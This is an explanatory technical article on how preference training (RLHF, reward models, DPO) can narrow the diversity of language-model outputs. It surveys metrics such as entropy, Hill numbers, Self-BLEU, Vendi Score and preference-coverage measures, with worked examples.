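# Measuring Diversity Loss in Preference Data and Reward Models

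## How preference training works and where diversity can be lost

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and produces a response by drawing from them. Developers first train it to predict text gathered largely from the web. At that stage, the model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. Much of this further training uses human preferences. People compare responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people chose. The standard version of this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

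People disagree about which response is better, sometimes because they rush or misread, and sometimes because their tastes, politics or cultures differ. Preference training combines their judgements into one model, and a preference that many people hold may not appear in what the model writes. To detect such a loss, a researcher needs to know what form preferences take at each stage of training.

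### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI set the pattern for preference training with InstructGPT, a family of models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Most of the responses came from the reference model. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, one for every pair. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, although OpenAI had screened them with a test and given them the same detailed instructions, so disagreement is normal in preference data even among a few dozen people selected for the job.

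Annotators make these comparisons, and their recorded choices are called preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers now collect this data. They sample candidate responses from the current family of models, because comparisons between another model's responses help training less. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred. Professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models. Other AI models also supply some of the judgements, in proportions that developers have not published. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with its collection methods. Outsiders therefore have little data to examine for diversity loss in the early stages.

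The next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define it as the probability that a person drawn at random from a population has that preference. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. The difference in scores equals the log-odds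 of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to the probability that they prefer $y_2$.

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. Of 100 people, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(d) = -60\log\sigma(d) - 40\log\sigma(-d)$$

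where $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B and the logarithms are natural. The slope of this loss is $100\,\sigma(d) - 60$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, and so

$$d = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405.$$

Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the judgements exactly as well as scores of 5.405 and 5, so developers choose the zero point by convention. The difference is also the same whether 60% of people always prefer A or every person prefers A 60% of the time, so the scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart. In practice the fit is rougher because, as Halpern and colleagues note, real feedback covers a sparse set of comparisons by a small subset of people, and the reward model has to extrapolate to other responses, prompts and annotators.

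### From a score to a policy

Developers now use the scores to change the language model. In this setting the model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the goal is a policy whose responses score well. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, however, and a policy under strong pressure to score well can drift into odd responses that the reward model happens to rate highly. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

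$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over prompts and then over the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departure. A large $\beta$, as Lambert explains, keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves more room to pursue reward. (Halpern and colleagues put $\beta^{-1}$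 in the same place, so in their formulas a large $\beta$ has the opposite effect.)

If training reached the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Two things follow for diversity. First, the score multiplies the reference model's probability, so a response to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero however many people would have liked it. Second, the odds of A against B in the trained policy equal the reference model's odds times $\exp(0.405/\beta)$. With a reference model that gives A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split; any smaller $\beta$ pushes A above 60%, and this is how optimisation can amplify a majority.

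Running reinforcement learning against a separate reward model is laborious. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which calls the procedure complex and often unstable, introduced a shortcut, DPO for short. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is awkward, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference that term cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the scores used to stand and minimise, over all recorded comparisons,

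$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one passed over. No separate reward model remains. The KL penalty has no term of its own either; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. For the 60/40 prompt the loss is lowest when the expression in the large brackets, taken for A against B, equals 0.405. In the ideal case, then, DPO and the longer route end at the same policy. A researcher can also read an implied score off a DPO-trained model by comparing its probabilities with those of the reference model, which matters for anyone who wants to inspect a reward that nobody fitted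 separately.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, starts with about a million examples of instructions and answers, continues with about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and merge them at the end. A finished model's lack of variety may therefore come from a stage that involved no human comparisons. Attributing it to preference training requires comparing the model just before preference training with the model just after.

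### Where loss can enter

Researchers can measure the 60/40 disagreement among the people, in the comparisons and the scores that developers fit to them, or in the probabilities with which the policy writes A or B, and the results may differ. For example, a dataset may contain all 100 judgements and a reward model may have the correct gap of 0.405, while the policy writes A nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that a reward model with good properties need not lead to a policy that shares them. More varied output also does not always represent people more accurately. A policy that writes A and B equally often is more varied than one that writes A 60% of the time, but it represents these 100 people less accurately.

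Loss can enter at six points along the way:

- Candidate responses: annotators cannot choose a view that none of the sampled responses expresses, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out.
- Choice of annotators: a preference that nobody in the hired workforce holds will be missing from the data, however common it is among the model's users.
- Merging of labels: developers who take a majority vote replace 60 judgements against 40 with the single label "A is better", a practice that Halpern and colleagues find in many prominent systems.
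- Reward fitting: one score per response has to serve everybody, and the scores can shift merely because the candidates include several near-copies of the same answer.
- Optimisation: the policy can move far more probability to A than the share of people who prefer it.
- Sampling settings: a low temperature, the setting that sharpens a model's probabilities when it generates text, can make the likeliest response almost the only one that users see.

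Early losses of diversity are harder to repair. Reweighting can restore some probability to a response if the data contain it, but as Wu and Bodhwani observe, no training method recovers responses that annotators never saw.

### Three aims

Whether a change counts as a loss depends on how the model is supposed to handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims, which most later work has adopted.

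The first is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" in political science, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A model meets this aim if it responds to a question with all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and including too many produces false balance.

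Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when a user or developer asks for it. It is hard to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to produce a stereotype instead of the views people in that group actually hold.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as a specified population does. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. But the model will also express harmful opinions often if they are common. Distributional pluralism also requires a target population, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one.

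Suppose the prompt asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets, an illustration that Wu and Bodhwani use, and let A argue in favour and B against. Three simple policies then fare quite differently:

| Policy | Presents the range of views | Steerable | Matches 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a fair summary of A and B, even to a user who asks for one side | Yes | No | No |
| Writes A in 60% of responses and B in 40%, whatever the user asks for | Only across many responses | No | Yes |
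| Writes A unless the user asks for the case against | No | Yes | No |

Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all of these aims. For example, they say Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict.

The distributional target is harder to determine than the 60/40 example suggests. With two responses, the share of people who prefer A is the share who would pick A. With three, pairwise comparisons may not determine the share who would pick each response. Suppose half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's first choice. If the population is instead divided equally among all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50/50, but each response is the first choice of a third of the population. A developer who has only the totals for each pair cannot tell which proportions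 the policy should match.

A measure that suits one aim can mislead about another. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group whose members split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model whose responses split 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, so the model scores well on a measure of distance between the two distributions. But it never gives the answer that 10% of the group holds, which is a failure if the aim is to preserve the range of views. A count of distinct views has the opposite problem, because a model can raise it by inventing positions that no one holds. Steerability needs a separate check, because a model that changes its answers on request to reflect a group may move towards the group's actual views or towards a caricature of them. Only answers from real members of the group can show which has happened.

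The evidence so far is uneven across the aims. Sorensen and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality before and after post-training, which is all the training after the first phase. They compared each model's answers with those of human populations using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. On opinion questions with the US public as the target, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It mostly rose for the other models too, except for GPT-3 on the personality questions. These models are now old, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training. It also measures only how closely the proportions of answers match. On the range of views, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large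 Language Models* (2026) relays a more hopeful suggestion, that present methods are compatible with Overton pluralism because long conversational answers usually include a few perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues noted that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so training on their preferences may reward a model for taking one side. Few studies could settle the question. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature by aim and by the human population each paper used as its standard, and only 4 of their 38 assignments concerned the range of views.

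## Measuring the spread of preferences and responses

To show that preference training has narrowed a model's output, a researcher must measure the spread of its responses before and after training. Spread is easiest to define when every response belongs to a known type, such as A or B in the 60/40 example.

### Entropy and effective numbers

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the type of the next response. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the responses, the entropy in bits is

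$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all responses are of one type and largest when all types are equally common. For the 60/40 split, $H = 0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.4 \times 1.322 = 0.971$ bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two types. Suppose training produces a policy that writes A 98% of the time. (If the reference model gives A and B equally often, a KL weight $\beta$ of about 0.1 is enough.) The entropy of the 98/2 split is only 0.14 bits.

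Ecologists use entropy to describe how many species share a habitat, and they usually convert it into an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. The effective number is $2^H$, or 1.96 types for 60/40 and 1.10 for 98/2. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, favour this scale because ratios on it make sense. Going from four equally common types to eight doubles the effective number but raises the entropy by only one bit.

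The effective number has several versions, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much weight common types get relative to rare ones. Order 0 counts the types that occur. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is $2^H$. Order 2 gives $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is the chance that two responses drawn at random have the same type.

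| Shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| 98/2 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 50/50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80/5/5/5/5 | 5 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

In the 98/2 split, the minority adds 1 type at order 0, 0.1 at order 1 and 0.04 at order 2. The choice of order can also reverse a comparison. A policy with one dominant answer and four rare ones can be more diverse at orders 0 and 1 than an even split between two answers, yet less diverse at order 2. Order 0 is useful for checking whether a view survives at all, though it counts a single stray response in a thousand as a full type. Order 2 describes what a typical user will see.

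None of these numbers depends on which type has which share. A policy that writes B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time has the same entropy as the 100 people, even though most of them prefer A. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit with simulated agents that had to serve many different preferences. They used the order-1 number to count the distinct trade-offs an agent offered, but it did not distinguish an agent that had specialised well from one that had become worse at everything.

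### Comparing free text

Language models write free text, which isn't already sorted into types. People or a trained classifier can sort the responses, but their mistakes make the entropy less accurate. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) raise this concern in *I've Seen How This Goes* about NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied output whose classifier is 79% accurate. The alternative is to compare the texts directly.

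Diversity should be measured by comparing several responses to the same prompt. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) contrasts this with an older practice of collecting one response to each of many prompts and measuring diversity across the whole set. Under the older practice, a model with one fixed answer per prompt can look diverse because the prompts are about different things.

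Take three responses to the question about car-free streets:

1. "The city should add more car-free streets."
2. "We need fewer roads open to cars."
3. "The city should not add more car-free streets."

Responses 1 and 2 express the same opinion in different words. Response 3 opposes them, in nearly the same words as response 1.

**Self-BLEU** adapts BLEU, a score that translation researchers use to compare a text with a reference text. BLEU calculates the share of the text's words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and applies a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU is the average score of each response against the others, so a high value means low diversity. Response 3 matches response 1 on 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 two-word runs, 3 of 6 three-word runs and 1 of 5 four-word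 runs, which gives 0.50. The reverse comparison gives 0.52 after the penalty, so Self-BLEU for this pair is 0.51. Responses 1 and 2 share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0.

**Distinct n-grams** is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ words) in a set of responses divided by the total number. Longer texts score lower, because a writer who goes on writing repeats common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore change the denominator. Suppose a writer drew each of $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words. A given word would be missing from one draw with probability $(V-1)/V$ and from all of them with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$. The expected number of different words is therefore $V[1-((V-1)/V)^C]$, and dividing the observed number $N$ by it gives the expectation-adjusted score:

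$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

If the random writer has a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the plain distinct score falls from 0.95 for a 100-word text to 0.63 for a 1,000-word text. The adjusted score averages 1 at both lengths.

Liu and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. The adjusted score had the higher rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.62 against 0.42 for the plain score on one set of conversations and 0.65 against 0.62 on film subtitles. Ten systems are too few to settle how much better the adjusted score is. Liu and colleagues also found that it still fell with length on Twitter data, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in calling it length-independent. With their vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the expected number of different words in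 a 100-word text is 99.8, so for small sets the adjusted score is almost the same as the plain one.

**Mean embedding distance** is meant to measure differences in meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, or list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, averages the results, and subtracts the average from 1. Tevet and Berant (2020) generalise this method in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They turn any measure of similarity between two sentences into a measure of diversity by averaging it over pairs and reversing the sign.

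Average pairwise distance rises more slowly as diversity grows. If similarity is 1 within a type and 0 between types, and the average includes each response paired with itself, the mean distance equals $1 - 1/D_2$. Two, four and eight equally common types then give mean distances of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875. The average can also miss repetition. Friedman and Dieng found that, by average distance, one molecule-generating model ranked among the most diverse they examined, even though its output included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

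Stasaski and Hearst introduced **diversity by logical entailment**, which uses a classifier to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier labels every ordered pair of responses. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and each neutral pair adds 0. In their example, three replies to a remark about hand-me-down clothes yield two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment, for a score of 1. A second version weights each pair by the classifier's confidence. A perfect classifier would score responses 1 and 2 at −2, and responses 1 and 3 at +2.

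### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi Score to bring the effective number to data without types. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and arranges the similarities of all $n$ responses in a matrix $K$. (The function must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that keeps the numbers in the next step from being negative.) The eigenvalues of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares $p_i$, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

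$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a similarity function that tracks opinion gives 0.8 to responses 1 and 2 and 0 to the other two pairs:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are $1.8/3 = 0.600$, $0.2/3 = 0.067$ and $1/3 = 0.333$. Their entropy is $0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366 = 0.853$, so the score is $\exp(0.853) = 2.35$. The score is above 2, even though there are only two opinions, because the paraphrases still count as slightly different. If their similarity were 1, the eigenvalues would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score would be 1.89, the ordinary effective number for a two-to-one split.

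Suppose the similarity function responds mainly to topic and gives 0.9 to every pair. The eigenvalues become 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, and the same three responses score 1.34. Friedman and Dieng list the score's dependence on the similarity function among the method's limitations. A Vendi Score means little unless the researcher also reports that function.

On real text, they compared captions for the same image, measuring similarity by shared n-grams. Five captions by different people scored 4.88 on average, while five from a model using beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, scored about three. Like the Hill numbers, the score can be computed at different orders. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these are sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

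### Hard cases

The measures fail in different places:

| Measure | One opinion, paraphrased | Opposed opinions, similar words | Random text | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Looks diverse | Looks repetitive | Looks very diverse | More chance matches, so looks less diverse |
| Distinct n-grams, adjusted | Looks diverse | Looks repetitive | Looks very diverse | Length effect only partly removed |
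| Mean embedding distance | Usually low, as it should be | Often too low, because the topic is the same | Can look diverse | One vector has to stand for several points |
| Entailment | Low, as it should be | High, as it should be | Classifier unreliable | A pair may both agree and disagree |
| Vendi Score | Depends on the similarity function | Depends on the similarity function | Can look very diverse | Depends on the similarity function |

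The second case matters most for a study of preferences because a single "not" can separate two groups of people. Only the entailment score addresses it directly, but that score misses differences that are not contradictions. If one person supports car-free streets for clean air and another supports them to help local shops, the two statements do not contradict each other, so the pair adds nothing to the score, although a reader might well want to see both reasons.

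Any measure computed only from the responses can score random text as diverse, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a measure of quality. Measures also fail in different ways, which is a reason to report several together. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied four measures to the Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and found that lexical diversity held steady or rose while semantic diversity fell.

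Length also complicates measurement, because all of these measures compare one response with another and miss variety within a response. A model that always writes the same fair summary of the case for and against car-free streets has an effective number of 1, so it looks fully collapsed even though that summary may be exactly what Overton pluralism requires.

### Checking the measures against people

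In the first of two tests of such measures, Tevet and Berant had language models write sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, expecting a good measure to rise with temperature. Across three writing tasks, distinct n-grams had rank correlations with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings of diversity. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes wording, so a measure can do well on this test without detecting differences in meaning.

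For the second test they asked crowdworkers to write five responses that differed as much as possible in content, and then to pick one of the five and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. The table gives the share of sets that each measure classed correctly with the best possible cut-off, where guessing would get half right:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
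|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Human raters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Embeddings measure diversity almost as well as people do on replies, but the gap is wider on the other two tasks. Human ratings also need care, because people in pilot studies rated varied sets as less diverse if the writing was poor. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge quality separately and then told them to ignore it when judging diversity. Raters also did better when they judged a whole set than when their scores for pairs were averaged, which suggests that averaging over pairs loses some information.

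Stasaski and Hearst computed the entailment score for the replies. Its rank correlation with the intended diversity was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for embeddings and 0.63 for human raters, but the confidence intervals overlap. When they also counted neutral pairs as diverse, the correlation dropped to 0.24. The number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings, about as strong as the full score's 0.64, so most of the useful signal seems to come from entailments.

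A language model can also do the rating. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that such ratings of sentences about everyday situations were 80.6% accurate when measured against those of expert annotators.

The hardest case for preferences is opposed opinions in nearly identical words. These tests contain few, if any, such cases, because the crowdworkers had instructions to vary their wording in both kinds of set. Passing the tests shows that a measure can recognise paraphrases of chat replies and story endings, but not that it can detect the loss of a minority political or moral view.

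### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues give a base model (one without post-training) the prompt and then the responses one after another, and record how surprising each response is given the earlier ones. This method uses no embeddings or pairs. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to a response, divided by the response's length in bytes. If the responses repeat each other, the later ones are easier to predict and their surprise is lower. Averaging the surprise at each position over many random orderings gives a curve, and its last point, $a_n$, is the average surprise of a response given $n-1$ others.

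Random text would have a high $a_n$, because seeing more of it never makes the rest easier to predict. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply $a_n$ by a coherence factor $C = 2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the base model's average surprise per byte when it reads each response alone. In a test on artificial sets of responses, the adjusted score correctly ranked pure noise (0.05) below paraphrases (0.09) and coherent responses of several kinds (0.19). But partial nonsense still scored too high, at 0.29 for responses with scrambled words and 0.41 for a mixture of coherent and incoherent responses.

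On Tevet and Berant's data, the score was less accurate than sentence embeddings on all nine tasks. In its best result, it classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for the embeddings. These figures may overstate the score's accuracy, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing the results. Using a larger base model did not improve the results. The method might detect similarities that pairwise comparisons can miss, such as when a response blends two earlier ones, but Khoriaty and colleagues have not yet examined such cases.

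Their work also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. On story endings, the first response in a low-diversity set had a surprise of 1.15 bits per byte, compared with 0.98 in a high-diversity set. The first response has no earlier response to resemble, so diversity can't explain the difference. Khoriaty and colleagues think the crowdworkers tended to pick their more dramatic endings to rephrase. A measure could therefore gain or lose accuracy on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to diversity.

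They then applied the score to successive training stages of OLMo 2, an openly released model. On one set of prompts, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after training on example answers, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Most of the drop came before the model had trained on any preference pairs. The evidence for the drop at the DPO stage is less clear, because they describe that drop as statistically significant in the text but list its p-value as 1.0 in the results table.

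### Sample size and sampling settings

Researchers see only a sample of a policy's responses, and entropy computed from a sample is too low on average. One reason is that small samples often miss rare types. More generally, the shares in a sample vary around the true shares, and because entropy is a concave function, samples that are more uneven than the policy lower the average by more than the others raise it. With five responses from a 60/40 policy, the expected estimate is 0.80 bits, compared with a true value of 0.971 bits. For $S$ types and $n$ responses, the shortfall is approximately $(S-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, so a policy sampled 50 times will tend to look more diverse than the same policy sampled five times.

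Self-BLEU, by contrast, rises as more responses are sampled. Its common form compares each response with all the others at once, so every additional response is another chance of a match. If a policy picks at random among ten sentences with no words in common, the expected Self-BLEU is the chance that a response has a duplicate in the sample. That chance is 10% with two responses, 34% with five and 86% with twenty, although the policy is the same. A version that averages over separate pairs avoids this problem.

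The other measures also depend on $n$. The entailment score is a sum over $n(n-1)$ pairs, so its possible range grows from ±20 with five responses to ±90 with ten. The Vendi Score cannot exceed $n$. Progressive surprise keeps falling as the base model reads more examples, even if the policy is diverse, so Khoriaty and colleagues require a fixed $n$. They also cut all responses to a prompt to the same length, because longer texts are easier to predict per byte. They lost 111 of their 300 prompts this way, because the common length was under 50 bytes.

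Equal sample sizes make a comparison fair, but small samples can still miss rare answers. If a policy gives one answer 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, ten responses have only an 18% chance of including the rarer answer, and it takes 149 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hill numbers of low order, which give rare answers the most weight, therefore need the most data.

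Sampling settings need the same attention. Suppose the first word of a response decides between A and B, and the model gives B a probability of 2%. A temperature of 0.6 reduces this to about 0.15%. Top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a total probability of 95%, removes B altogether. Karouzos and colleagues used these two settings for every model, with 16 responses per prompt, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Khoriaty and colleagues drew ten responses at temperature 1.0 with no cut-off. Either choice allows a fair comparison between models within one study, but the two studies' diversity scores are not comparable. With the settings Karouzos and colleagues used, a minority response like B would never appear, however many responses they drew.

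## Measuring coverage of human preferences

Measures of spread use only a model's outputs, so they can't show whether the variety in those outputs matches anything people want. Preference coverage, by contrast, is the share of a stated set of human preferences that a dataset, reward model or policy serves to a stated standard. The definition leaves the set and the standard open, and researchers have chosen them so differently that coverage figures from two papers are rarely comparable.

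### Four choices

Most coverage measures share a general form:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $i$ runs over the members of the set, $w_i$ is the weight of a member, $s_i$ measures how well the model serves it, and $t$ is the lowest value that counts as serving it. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A researcher has to choose the set, the weights and the standard, and decide whether $s_i$ describes one model or the best that a collection of models can offer.

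Suppose 60 residents of a city want more car-free streets, 30 want none, and 10 want a trial period first. Each resident rates how well a response represents their view, from 1 to 5. Model 1's response gets average ratings of 4.5, 3.8 and 2.0 from the three groups, and model 2's response gets 2.0, 3.0 and 4.6.

| What the researcher scores | Cut-off | Groups count equally | Groups count by size |
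|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Above 4 | 33% | 60% |
| Model 1 | 3.75 or more | 67% | 90% |
| Better of models 1 and 2 | Above 4 | 67% | 70% |
| Better of models 1 and 2 | 3.75 or more | 100% | 100% |

Coverage ranges from 33% to 100%, even though the responses and ratings are the same throughout. Equal weights make the 10 residents who want a trial count as much as the 60 supporters, but they also make the result depend on how finely the researcher divides people. If the researcher splits the supporters into two groups, one that cares about clean air and one that cares about local shops, and both are satisfied, coverage under equal weights rises from 33% to 50%.

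Five measures from recent work make the four choices like this:

| Measure | Set | Weight | Standard | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton coverage | Clusters of opinion on a question | Equal | Average rating of the cluster above a cut-off | Usually one response |
| LLM-Cov | Responses that people wrote | Each response counts once | A model's response lies close enough | Many responses, usually from one model |
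| Abandoned Preference Mass (reversed) | Ways of weighting several objectives | Equal | At least 90% of a baseline's value | One agent that takes the weighting as an input |
| Cluster coverage | Clusters of prompts | Equal | Accuracy above 60% | One model or an archive |
| Grid coverage | Cells in a grid of behaviours | Equal | Behaviour of that kind occurs | One model or a collection |

In the theory of offline learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset, "coverage" also refers to how well the data support a policy. A common measure is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If 98% of those responses are A and 2% are B, a policy that writes B 40% of the time has a ratio of 20, and the data support it poorly. The ratio doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so it would still be 20 if every annotator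 had preferred B.

### Coverage of viewpoints

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, so it leads naturally to a coverage measure. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two standards in existing studies. Some researchers take a list of values and check how many appear in a model's output. Others ask people how much they agree with the model's statement. A response that mentions in passing that "some residents object" might meet the first standard even if those residents feel badly represented.

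OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), uses people's ratings of model responses. It has 60 questions, and people's own answers to each question form clusters of opinion. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a version of the benchmark, a cluster counts as covered if its members' average rating of the response exceeds 4 out of 5, and the benchmark score is an average over questions. In the paper's version, a language model predicts each person's rating, and the prompt is modified because some of the models under test had learned to present a range of views in one answer. Its scores shouldn't be compared with scores from the original benchmark.

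An average rating can hide dissent inside a cluster. If four members give 5 and one gives 1, the average is 4.2 and the cluster counts as covered. Coverage also depends on the cut-off. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the measure to statements meant to bridge factions among AI agents that stand in for lawmakers, and sets the cut-off at 3.75. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3 meet that cut-off but not the original, stricter one. Every faction has the same weight whatever its size. Longer statements can address more factions, so a model might raise its coverage just by writing more.

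A model can also raise its coverage score by listing positions indiscriminately. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to pair coverage with validity, a check that people support the positions a model generates. They also recommend removing duplicates, so that two paraphrases of a position count once. The reference set needs scrutiny too, since the score depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them reasonable, and how disagreements between those judges were handled. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the set vary between groups of people instead of assuming that everybody would accept one list.

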